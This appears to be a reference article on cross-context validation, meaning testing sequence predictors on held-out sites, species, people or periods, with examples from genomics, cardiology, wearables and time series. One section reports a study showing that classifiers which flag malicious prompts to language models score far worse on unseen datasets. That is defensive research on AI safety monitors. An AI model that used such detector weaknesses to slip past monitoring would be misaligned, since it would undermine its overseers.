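# Cross-context validation: testing whether a sequence predictor generalises beyond its training distribution

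## Sequence predictors, contexts and held-out data

Cross-context validation tests a predictive model on data from places, people, periods or other settings absent from its training data. Researchers apply it to models of text, DNA, heart traces, machine sensors and event logs, usually to find out whether a model will work in a new setting before they use it there. It is related to ordinary cross-validation, which statisticians have used in some form since the 1930s. Ordinary cross-validation tests on a random share of one pool of data, while cross-context validation sets aside a whole hospital, species or year.

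### Sequence predictors

A sequence predictor is a model that takes a sequence and predicts its next element, its continuation or a label for it. The most familiar kind is the language model, which takes the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Other sequence predictors work with numbers, such as a model that predicts the next temperature reading inside a pump from the last few hours of readings.

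Other sequence predictors produce labels. Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that attach to particular stretches of DNA. In *Transfer String Kernel for Cross-Context DNA-Protein Binding Prediction*, Singh, Lanchantin and colleagues (2016) built a model that predicts whether a given transcription factor binds (+1) or not (−1) to a short stretch of DNA, represented as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The training labels come from laboratory experiments that map a protein's binding sites across a genome. These experiments are slow and expensive, and nobody has run them for many important cell types and organisms, so a model that worked outside its training data would be useful. The 2016 model compares strings by the short runs of letters they share, allowing a few mismatches. Newer models such as *TFBS-Finder* (2025) do the same task with neural networks.

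### Training, loss and held-out data

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its predictions fit a set of examples. A loss function measures the fit by turning each prediction and its outcome into a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A model that forecasts sensor readings might use squared error, which gives a loss of 9 if it predicts 71 degrees and the reading is 74. Models that output probabilities usually use log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened.

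What a user wants to know is the loss to expect on data still to come. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, writes this quantity, the risk of a fitted model $f$, as

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\ell(X, f),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function, $X$ is a new example and $\mathbb{E}_X$ is the average over all the examples that might turn up. Nobody can observe the risk directly. The loss on the training data is a poor substitute, and usually too low, because training fits a model to the accidents of its examples as well as to their regularities. The psychologist Edward Cureton had already described this in 1951, in a passage that de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, quote: a least-squares fit "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data".

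The remedy is held-out data, examples that the modeller sets aside before training and uses only for scoring.

### K-fold cross-validation and the independent-draws assumption

Holding out a single test set costs training data, and if the set is small its score depends heavily on which examples landed in it. K-fold cross-validation gets round this by giving every example a turn in the test set:

1. Divide the $n$ examples at random into $K$ groups of equal size, the folds.
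2. Set one fold aside, train a fresh model on the other $K-1$ folds, and record its loss on each example in the fold set aside.
3. Repeat until each fold has been the test set once.
4. Average the $n$ recorded losses.

In symbols, with $f_{-k}$ for the model that never saw fold $k$,

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{cv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i \in \text{fold } k} \ell(X_i, f_{-k}).$$

With 1,000 stretches of DNA and $K=5$, K-fold cross-validation trains five models, each on 800 stretches, and scores each on the remaining 200. The average of the five scores estimates how well a model trained on 800 examples performs. The deployed model is normally trained on all 1,000, so the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic. Five and ten are the common choices of $K$. Setting $K=n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, makes each test set a single example and is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

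A K-fold estimate can be computed on any data, but interpreting it requires an assumption. In Lei's setting, every example is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. "Independently" means that one example gives no information about which others were drawn, and "the same distribution" means that a single, unchanging process generated them all. Under these assumptions, the expected value of the K-fold estimate equals the expected risk of a model trained on as many examples as each of the K models was. That risk is measured over further draws from the same distribution, so the theorem does not apply to next year's data if they come from a different one.

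Sequence data can violate both parts of the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed. Two ten-second windows from one patient's heart trace are not independent, because they resemble each other far more than windows from two patients do. Data from a new hospital, with other machines and other patients, may not match the training distribution, which is the process that generated the training data, including its mix of contexts. Statisticians have adapted cross-validation to time series and other dependent data, which deals with the lack of independence. This report is about the change in distribution.

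### What counts as a context

A context is a source or setting that shaped a body of data. A *source* can be a newspaper archive used to train a language model that will later process forum posts. A *site* can be a hospital, and a *person* can be the wearer of a motion sensor, whose gait affects every recording. For a model of server logs, the context may be a *period*, such as the year before a software upgrade. In genomics it is often a *species*. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained on mouse DNA and tested on human DNA for fourteen transcription factors. These kinds overlap, and a field may need finer ones. TFBS-Finder, for example, was trained on one cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing) and tested on others.

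The condition that a test context contributed nothing to training is strict, and some models do not fully meet it. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* tests how DNA models trained on human data perform on the mouse genome. It leaves out Enformer, a well-known model, because Enformer's training included mouse data, and a test on mouse would probably have suffered from leakage (information about the test data that reaches the model through training or model selection). Singh and colleagues fall short of the condition in a milder way, because their method never uses human labels in training but does use unlabelled human DNA sequences to tune the model to the human genome.

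### Two ways in which contexts differ

A sequence predictor takes an input $x$, such as a stretch of DNA or the first half of a sentence, and predicts an outcome $y$, such as a label or the next word. A context consists of $P(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$, how likely each outcome is given that input. Either can change between contexts.

In covariate shift, only $P(x)$ changes. Genomes are full of repeat elements, sequences that occur in many copies, and species differ in which repeats they carry. *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* identifies these repeats as a complication for models that must work across species. Suppose that a repeat is rare in mouse DNA and common in human DNA, and that the protein treats it identically in both. A model trained on mouse DNA will have seen few examples of the repeat, but what it learned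 from them still applies to human DNA.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome. For a language model trained on American news from 2007, "the current president of the United States is" is such an input. Its correct continuation in 2007 was wrong by 2010, and more text from 2007 would not have helped. The model also has little basis for predicting "Obama" after "President Barack", but mostly because that input was rare in 2007. After "the president of the United States, George W.", "Bush" is right in any year, so there is no concept shift.

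Labels can shift in this way even when the thing being labelled has not changed. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) combined electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources. Four used a coding standard with a label for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal pacing. The fifth, a hospital in Shandong, used a standard without that label. An abnormal recording with normal pacing could therefore carry the label in one collection but not in another. The researchers had to fill in the missing labels with a separate statistical model before making any comparisons.

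The distinction matters because the two kinds of shift call for different remedies. Singh and colleagues assume covariate shift, and under that assumption there is a neat correction. The weight that makes a mouse example count as it would in human data is

$$\frac{P_{\text{human}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{mouse}}(x,y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P_{\text{human}}(x)}{P(y \mid x)\,P_{\text{mouse}}(x)} = \frac{P_{\text{human}}(x)}{P_{\text{mouse}}(x)}.$$

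The label term cancels, so one can estimate the weights from unlabelled sequences alone. A type of stretch that makes up 1% of the mouse data and 3% of the human data gets a weight of three. Under concept shift the label term does not cancel, and weights that depend only on the inputs cannot correct for training labels that are wrong in the new context. Weighting also cannot help with inputs that never occur in the mouse data. It is unclear how often the covariate-shift assumption holds for binding sites, because binding varies not only between species but also between cell types in one body, even though those cells share nearly all their DNA.

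### Where the practice comes from

The oldest form of the idea is a single random split. In 1931 Selmer Larson, who studied regression equations in education, divided a sample at random to see how much accuracy an equation lost on new cases. He did this because people use such an equation on "data other than those from which it was derived". De Rooij and colleagues trace the two-fold version, in which each half of the sample takes a turn as the test set, to Charles Mosier in 1951. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey gave the first clear general account of leave-one-out in 1968, and *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) credits its full introduction to Stone, Allen and Geisser, who worked independently in the mid-1970s.

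Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, distinguished divisions of the data that the statistician controls, such as a random split, from those outside the statistician's control. Later accounts of K-fold tend to omit this distinction. Stone's example of an uncontrolled division was a set of criminological studies in which the sample used to build the predictor and the sample used to test it could be several years apart. Testing across such a gap is cross-context validation, with periods as the contexts. *Fooling Yourself with Cross-Validation* (1983), an article in *Personnel Psychology*, argued that partitioning one sample allows for random sampling error but does not detect a sample that misrepresents the population, because both parts misrepresent it in the same way.

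Medical statisticians distinguish internal from external validation. Internal validation tests a model on the patient population it came from, by cross-validation or a similar method. External validation tests it on new patients, and de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, divide it into three types: temporal (the same setting at a later time), geographical (another place) and domain (another clinical context, such as surgical patients instead of emergency ones). Internal-external cross-validation is a hybrid that leaves out each hospital or dataset in turn and trains on the rest. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend it for models developed from several centres, because all the data still go into the final model. They dislike the word "validated", which many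 readers take as a seal of approval. Stone made the same complaint fifty years earlier and preferred "assessment".

By 2011, computer vision researchers were ranking object-recognition methods on a handful of image collections, each supposedly a sample of the same visual world. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) compared how well a detector trained on one collection performed on its "native" test set and on the other collections. They took six collections that all contained cars and people, trained on each with a fixed number of examples, and tested every resulting model on all six. The scores form what is here called a transfer matrix, with training contexts as rows and test contexts as columns. They complained in the paper that virtually nobody published such tests, but later conceded on the project's web page that they had since learned of "a few heroic efforts".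 The same design can be used unchanged for sequence predictors.

### The names it goes by

Because each field arrived by its own road, a search under one name will miss most of the literature.

| Name | Where it is common | What the test set holds |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Clinical prediction | New patients, usually from another time or place |
| Internal-external, or leave-one-site-out, validation | Clinical prediction | Each hospital or dataset in turn |
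| Leave-source-out, multiple-source or leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation | Medical signals and scans | Each data source in turn |
| Leave-subject-out cross-validation | Medical signals, wearable sensors | All the recordings of one person |
| Cross-dataset generalisation | Computer vision | Other image collections |
| Cross-corpus evaluation | Speech and language processing | A corpus absent from training |
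| Leave-one-domain-out | Machine-learning research on new domains | Each domain in turn |
| Cross-species or cross-cell-line validation | Genomics | Another species or cell line |

Several of these share one design, leave-one-context-out, which holds out each context in turn and trains on all the rest. The names are not exact synonyms. External validation, as Collins and colleagues define it, can include a fresh sample from the same population, which is not a new context. De Hond and colleagues use "domain" in a narrow clinical sense, but in machine learning it covers almost any context. Plain leave-one-out holds out one example and leaves the rest of its context in the training data.

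### The question the test answers

Let $P_c$ be the distribution of sequences in context $c$, and let $R_c(f)$ be the risk of a model $f$ on sequences drawn from $P_c$. K-fold cross-validation on data pooled from several contexts estimates the average of $R_c$ over those contexts, weighted by each context's share of the data. Cross-context validation estimates $R_c(f)$ for a context outside the pool.

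A hospital considering a model can use data from its own patients to estimate the model's risk there. A developer who hopes to sell the model widely needs to know the risk at a typical new hospital, and one test site provides only a single observation of that. Leinonen and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Geras and co-workers that leaving out whole sources gives an unbiased estimate of expected performance on a new source. The result assumes that the sources are drawn independently, so the hospitals in the study have to resemble a random sample of the hospitals where the model will be used.

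## What a random held-out split measures, and what it misses

In a random held-out split, almost every hospital or archive in the training data also contributes to the test set. A model can therefore score very well and still predict poorly at a hospital that wasn't in its training data.

### Two expected losses

Suppose the training data come from $C$ contexts, and context $c$ supplies a share $w_c$ of them. With $R_c(f)$ for the risk of model $f$ in context $c$, as before, a random split estimates

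$$R_{\text{same}}(f) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,R_c(f),$$

the expected loss on new sequences from the same mix of contexts. The expected loss on a context absent from training is

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q}\,R_c(f),$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of new contexts in which people will use the model. The difference $R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{same}}$ is the raw gap.

The first sum contains only terms from training contexts, which are the terms that training reduces. Another million records from the same three hospitals would make the estimate of $R_{\text{same}}$ more precise, but would provide almost no information about the predictor's performance at a fourth hospital.

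A gap can open even when training goes perfectly. Under log loss, the best possible predictor for the pooled data is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P(c \mid x)\,P_c(y \mid x),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ came from context $c$. If the inputs carry clear traces of their origin, one of these probabilities is close to 1, and the best prediction is whatever usually happens in that context. Suppose that hospital A's heart monitors leave a faint hum in the signal and 90% of its recordings are abnormal, while hospital B's leave no hum and 10% are abnormal. A model that detects only the hum gets 90% of a random test set right. In hospital C, where the monitors hum and 10% of recordings are abnormal, it gets 10% right. The model was not wrong about the pooled data, in which a hum really does predict an abnormal heart.

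### Recognising the source

The hum is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the training contexts but is not part of what the model was meant to learn. Sequences contain many such traces of their source, such as sampling rates, file headers, stock phrases and a newspaper's punctuation habits. They do the most harm when each source supplies mainly one label, because the model can then predict the label by recognising the source.

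*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of what a random split can miss. Its data are images, not sequences, but the problem comes from pooling 5,814 scans of mouse skulls from 23 separate studies. On a random split, a neural network distinguished mutant mice from controls with an accuracy of 0.872. A second classifier, given only the name of the study, reached 0.874. It could do so because 78% of the controls came from four surveys of ordinary mouse strains that included no mutants.

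The network's errors are better evidence that it was recognising studies than the equal scores are, since a network that had learned the anatomy could have scored the same. It mistook 4% of the controls from the strain surveys for mutants, but 68% of the controls from studies that also supplied mutants. Schuler and Schuler then built a smaller dataset in which study, strain, age group and sex no longer predicted the label, and held out one study at a time. The retrained network's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) averaged between 0.63 and 0.65. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example (here a mutant) above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some of the drop in performance may be biological, because different mutations change the skull in different ways.

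Such nesting is common in pooled collections. In *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026), which tests models that identify tree species from laser scans, 18 of the 33 species each occur in only one of the 25 datasets.

### Neighbouring windows and familiar people

Researchers usually cut long recordings into short windows before training. If they split the windows at random, windows from the same recording end up in both the training and test sets. Ten-second windows that start one second apart share nine seconds with each neighbour. If 80% of the windows go to training, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours is among them. Windows that do not overlap can still be nearly as informative about each other, because most signals change slowly. Peng (2017), in *Model building with time series data*, quotes Alex Smolyanskaya's warning that holding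 out some points of a series "doesn't necessarily remove all their associated information".

The same thing happens on a larger scale when one person's records appear on both sides of the split. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. They imagine two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two patients who walk at 0.6 and 0.2, each with ten records. When the records are split at random, the model is always right because it has already seen each person's speed and diagnosis. When whole people are held out, accuracy drops to about 50%. The random split rewards the model for identifying people, which is easier than diagnosing the disease.

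They found the same effect in real recordings from smartphone motion sensors. Thirty people sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed up and down stairs, and a model had to identify the activity from 2.56-second windows. When they split the data by record, the error was about 2%, whether they used two people or thirty. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with thirty.

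Saeb and colleagues used a simulation to check the error estimates from splitting by person and splitting by record. Each simulated measurement combined an effect of the disease, a fixed characteristic of the person and some variation between records. They measured the true error by testing the trained models on ten new simulated people. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record gave one that was far too low. The discrepancy shrank as the number of people grew from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to identify, but it did not disappear.

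They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split their data by record. Among the papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by person. The papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so the split may not explain all of that difference.

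### Malicious prompts: Fomin's study

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the raw gap for text classifiers that label prompts to a large language model as malicious or benign. Published AUCs for these classifiers are often above 0.99, and Fomin suspected that the evaluations were too easy.

The benchmark pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, of which 47% are malicious. Fomin passed each sample through a language model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to predict from them whether the sample was malicious. Fomin first ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation with all the datasets mixed together. Fomin then merged a very small dataset into a larger one built on the same template, which left 17, and held out each in turn.

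| Language model that supplied the activations | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Judging by cross-validation, the classifier trained on Llama activations ranks 4 in every 1,000 malicious–benign pairs the wrong way round. When whole datasets are held out, it misranks 88. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between the two methods across the four models, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. Cross-validation also hid the differences between the models, which all scored within 0.3 points of one another. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets were no better at revealing these problems. The Llama-based classifier scored 0.997 on them because the test prompts came from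 the same sources as the training prompts.

The pooled AUC ranks prompts scored by 17 separately trained classifiers against each other, and their scores may not share a scale, which could explain part of the 8.4-point gap for Llama. Accuracy within a single dataset avoids this problem, and it fell too, though very unevenly, from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. (These pairs of figures use somewhat different samples of each dataset.) On one wholly malicious dataset, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the prompts and the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, reports a similar spread. Its simple word-frequency classifier wrongly flagged between 50% and 93% of the harmless add-ons, depending on which of four sources was held out.

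The make-up of the benchmark may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can get the label by recognising the dataset. The gap was still 12.5 points on the five datasets with a real mixture of both.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right only about 14% of the time.

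That shows that the information is present, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier relies on it. To look for signs of reliance, Fomin refitted the classifier, leaving out one dataset at a time, and looked for features whose weight fell by more than half or changed sign in at least one refit. Fourteen of the 50 most heavily weighted features did so, though the count ranges from 7 to 28 with a stricter or looser cut-off. Switching off those fourteen changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

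Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. One trained the classifier against an adversary that tried to identify the dataset. Others gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the kinds of attack. Switching off shortcut features in the Gemma version helped most, adding 0.7 points. The largest loss, 1.75 points, came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best separated the datasets. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset seem also to carry some information about whether a prompt is malicious. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and cut it by 34.4 on another. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better method may exist.

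### When a random split is the right test

Many models are used only in the contexts they were trained on. A factory that trains a fault predictor on its forty pumps, and will run it on the same pumps, needs to know $R_{\text{same}}$. If pump 17 always rattles, the model should learn that. Holding out whole pumps would test the model without such knowledge and make it look worse than it will be in service. Despite their warnings, Schuler and Schuler call a random split appropriate for a claim about new samples from the same contributors. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on the evaluation of language technology and reaches much the same view, that the purpose of the evaluation should decide the split.

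Even in the factory, a random split can go wrong if the model trains on Thursday's readings and is then tested on Wednesday's. Forecasters often test only on later data for this reason, but Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* that this is not always necessary.

Their result concerns autoregressive models, which predict each value of a series from the $p$ values before it:

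$$y_t = g(y_{t-1}, \ldots, y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

To fit such a model, one rearranges the series into rows, each with $p$ past values and the value that followed. Bergmeir and colleagues proved that standard K-fold cross-validation can be used on these rows if the model is purely autoregressive and its errors $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated. This holds even though the outcome in one row is an input in the next, which makes a random split resemble the leak described above. Roughly, the model already receives the past values as inputs, and when the errors are uncorrelated, the other rows give little help in predicting the part of the outcome that those values don't predict. In their simulations and a real example, K-fold compared well with testing on later data, probably in part because it uses more of a short series.

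The conditions are fairly narrow:

- The inputs are past values of the series itself, with no outside variables such as weather or price.
- The model uses enough past values to leave no pattern in its errors. Caceres and Hyndman, in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, the documentation for a software version of the procedure, recommend a Ljung–Box test, which looks for correlation between errors at different times. If the test finds any, the cross-validated error may be too low and should not be used.
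- The series is stationary, meaning that the process behind it does not change over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) adds that one can sometimes get there by first removing a trend or a seasonal cycle.
- The model can cope with gaps. Recurrent neural networks carry an internal state from one time step to the next, so deleting random stretches of the series usually rules them out.

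Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, has since argued that a small bias remains even when the errors are well behaved. Write $\mu_i$ for the predictable part of $y_i$, and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ for the prediction of a model fitted without row $i$. The squared error on the row left out is

$$(y_i - \tilde\mu_{-i})^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + 2(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_{-i})\,\varepsilon_i + (\mu_i - \tilde\mu_{-i})^2.$$

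The last term separates good models from bad, and the comparison is fair if the middle term averages to zero. It does with independent data, because the fit does not depend on $\varepsilon_i$. In a time series, $\varepsilon_i$ is part of $y_i$, which is an input in the next row and also influences later values. Those rows are in the training set, so the fitted model depends slightly on $\varepsilon_i$ even though row $i$ was held out. This bias shrinks as the series gets longer. Lusompa proves that it exists but does not measure it. The main practical concern is that it could change which of several models scores best on a short series.

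A stationary series stays in a single context, so the theorem concerns $R_{\text{same}}$. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that if the process changes abruptly after the data end, testing on the latest data will miss the change, just as K-fold does.

### The dispute over splitting by person

Two reviewers disagreed with parts of the paper by Saeb and colleagues, and the journal published the argument as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Max Little thought that splitting by record could be valid. Suppose each record is generated by picking a person at random, then drawing a record from that person's own distribution. The records will cluster by person, but they are still independent draws from one overall distribution, which is all that K-fold requires. Splitting by person then creates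 a problem, because the training and test sets no longer share a distribution. Little supported this with data from speech tests of people with Parkinson's disease. Successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), yet each person's distribution of the feature he examined differed from everyone else's.

Little's reasoning is correct under its assumption that the next record comes from someone already in the dataset, because a random split correctly estimates the error on such records. But a diagnostic test will be used on people who were never in the dataset. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the right split depends on this difference. If the predictor is for new patients, the expected error has to average over people, and all of a person's data must stay on one side of the split. If it is for following a known patient, the error is conditional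 on that person, whose earlier records belong in the training set and later ones in the test set.

Saeb and colleagues replied that, with a random split and a small enough group, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. They added that a random split is wrong even for monitoring a known patient, because it lets the model learn from the patient's later data.

Their argument about diagnosis is stronger, but two of Little's other objections still hold. First, holding out people leaves fewer to learn from, so ordinary K-fold's slight overestimate of error can become severe when a study has few people. The smartphone data support this, since the error fell from 27% to 7% as more people went into training. Second, a split by person catches only shortcuts that depend on who the person is. If all the healthy volunteers in a study are younger than the patients, a model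 can detect age instead of disease and still pass, because the held-out people have the same age pattern as the rest. Little suggested running both splits and, if they disagree, looking for the confound and fixing it. In the age example, though, the two splits could agree and both be wrong. Exposing that shortcut would require testing on people recruited differently, for instance by another clinic whose healthy volunteers were as old as its patients.

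## Choosing contexts and building the splits

Before splitting the data, evaluators should write down where people will use the predictor and what will be new to it there. Those things also have to be new to the predictor in the test set.

### From the claim to the held-out axis

The held-out axis is the kind of context that a split keeps apart.

| Where people will use the predictor | Axis to hold out | What training and test data may share |
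|---|---|---|
| On text from publishers outside the training data | Source | Period and topic |
| In other hospitals | Site | Period |
| On new patients of the same hospital | Person | Hospital and equipment |
| On the same machines next year | Time, with later data as the test set | The machines |
| On an organism that nobody has studied in the laboratory | Species | The protein in question |
| On a new kind of problem | Task | The format of the input |

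*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, chooses the axis separately for each dataset. In its code-completion task, a model predicts the next token (a word or symbol) in a Python file. Programmers will use such a tool on projects outside its training data, so the training and test files come from different GitHub repositories, with more than 5,300 in the training set. For a model that labels land use in satellite images, the data are split by time, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. *WILDS* selects datasets on which models lose a lot of accuracy, so it cannot show how large a drop is typical.

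One dataset can often support several claims. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents a benchmark for recognising activities from wearable sensors, with separate tests for new people, new sensor positions, new datasets and later times. One of its datasets, DSADS, has eight volunteers and five sensor positions, and the benchmark uses it to test both new people and new positions. Holding out a position leaves all eight people in the training data, so a good score on that test doesn't support a claim about new wearers.

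Metadata usually makes some axes easier to hold out than others, but the easiest axis may not test the intended claim. HAROOD tests on later times by cutting each series into chronological segments. This checks whether a model generalises across changes within a recording, but it provides little evidence about how the model will perform on next year's data.

Two axes can also coincide by accident. Jablonowska, Lagioia and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Cross-Market Generalization Capability of the CLAUDETTE System*, tested a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. They held out one market sector at a time (finance, health, games or travel). They had added the finance and health contracts to the collection later than the others, so a test on finance is partly a test on newer contracts. They suggest that the drafting date could explain some of the unfamiliar wording.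 Before fixing a split, it is worth tabulating the contexts against every other known property, such as year, device and language.

### Single-class, unequal and crossed contexts

Some contexts contain only one class, as do most of the prompt datasets in Fomin's study. On such a test set, AUC is undefined because there are no positive–negative pairs to rank. If the set contains only malicious prompts, one can measure the share that the model catches but not its false alarm rate. The best remedy is to collect the missing class from the same source. If that isn't possible, one can hold out a malicious-only and a benign-only dataset together, but any difference in style between them may make the classes easier or harder to separate than in real traffic.

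Contexts may also have different sets of labels. The four collections in HAROOD's cross-dataset test have between 6 and 19 activities each, and the test uses six. Even when contexts share the same labels, the proportions can differ. *Same vs. other cross-validation in supervised machine learning* (Hocking, 2024) gives pixel counts for sonar images of four river beds. The task is to detect hard ground where sturgeon can spawn, which makes up about 15% of the pixels in one river and 31% in another. On some of the rivers, a linear model made more errors than always guessing the more common class, even when it had been trained on the same river.

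Very unequal context sizes cause two problems. The CLAUDETTE collection has 24 health contracts, 21 from finance, 18 from games, 8 from travel and 71 that fit none of these sectors. The 71 always stay in the training set, so no test measures how well the classifier handles them. Travel had the lowest score, an F1 of 0.675 against 0.741 for health. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged clauses that are unfair, and recall, the share of unfair clauses that the classifier flags.) But the travel score comes from eight contracts, and two of them, from Airbnb and Expedia, account for about 67% of the false alarms, so it may reflect how those two companies draft contracts more than anything about travel.

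A sensible policy is to set a minimum number of independent sequences for a test context and leave smaller contexts in the training set. A very large context can dominate training, but using only a random sample of its sequences limits this. Merging small contexts is reasonable only if the merged group still fits the claim being tested, which a group called "other" rarely does.

Sometimes a developer has to hold out two axes together. Suppose they have equal amounts of data from five hospitals in each of five years, and want to know how a model will perform at a new hospital next year. The data form a grid of 25 cells. The test set is one cell, a single hospital's final year. The training set is the 16 cells from the other four hospitals' first four years. The other eight cells belong in neither set, because each shares a hospital or a year with the test cell.

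Those eight cells are still useful for scoring the same trained model. Four are the training hospitals in the final year, where only the period is new, and the other four are the held-out hospital's first four years, where only the hospital is new. Repeating this for each hospital takes five training runs. By contrast, the satellite task in WILDS holds out years but uses the same world regions for training and testing, so it tests a claim about future images of known regions. A grid is unnecessary when one axis is nested in another. For example, if every patient attends a single hospital, holding out the hospital also holds out its patients.

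### Four designs and what they cost

With $S$ contexts and one fixed group of training settings, the main designs need the following numbers of training runs.

| Design | Procedure | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer matrix | Train one model on each context alone. Score every model on every context, using sequences kept back from training for a model's own context. | $S$ |
| Leave-one-context-out | Train on $S-1$ contexts and score on the one left out. Repeat until each has been left out once. | $S$ |
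| Earlier to later | Choose a cut-off date. Train on the data before it and score on the data after it. Move the cut-off forward and repeat if there is enough data. | 1 per cut-off, so at most $S-1$ for $S$ periods |
| One untouched final context | Put one context away. Make every decision using the other $S-1$, then train once on all of those and score once on the context put away. | 1, plus the runs spent on making decisions |

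A transfer matrix provides a lot of detail for the amount of training it requires, since nine runs yield 81 scores. It can show that a model trained on hospital A does well at B even though one trained on B does badly at A. But each model learns from a single context, so the matrix tends to understate how well a model trained on all the available data could do.

Leave-one-context-out is closer to normal practice, where the developer trains on all the available data. But people tend to look at the scores, change the model and run it again, and after a few rounds every context has influenced the design. Keeping one context untouched until the end protects against this, but it provides only one observation, and that context may be unusually easy or hard. If there are enough contexts, it makes sense to use leave-one-context-out during development and then test on an untouched context.

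These counts grow quickly when a study compares settings and repeats each run to average out the randomness in training. With four groups of people, 20 combinations of settings and three repeats, Lu and colleagues needed 240 runs for each training method. The whole benchmark, with 16 methods and two kinds of network, took 88,320 runs.

### SOAK: Same, Other and All

A poor score on a new context has at least two explanations. Its sequences may differ from the training data, or they may simply be hard to predict. In 2026 Hocking, Thibault and colleagues, in *Same/Other/All K-Fold Cross-Validation*, published a design that helps to separate them by adding a model trained on the test context itself. They call it SOAK. Every example gets a context label and a fold number from 1 to $K$. Then:

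1. Choose a test context and a fold. The test set is the part of that context that lies in that fold.
2. Train a Same model on the test context's remaining folds.
3. Train an Other model on the remaining folds of all the other contexts.
4. Train an All model on the remaining folds of every context, including the test context.
5. Score all three models on the test set.
6. Repeat for every fold and every test context.

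Each test context then has $K$ errors for each model. Let $d_k$ be the Other model's error minus the Same model's error in fold $k$. The paired test computes

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{K}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation, and compares $t$ with a t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. Pairing helps because all three models face the same test examples, so a hard fold raises every error and mostly cancels out. A second test compares All with Same. Both tests concern the contexts in hand, and Hocking and colleagues warn that the results may not represent contexts collected later.

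If the contexts are alike, All should do best because it has the most data. If they differ, Same should do best, Other should do clearly worse, and All should fall in between.

SOAK takes $3SK$ training runs as described, or 120 for four contexts and ten folds. The All training set depends only on the fold, so one All model per fold can serve every test context, which reduces the total to $(2S+1)K$, or 90. With only two contexts, the Other model for one is the Same model for the other, so $3K$ runs are enough.

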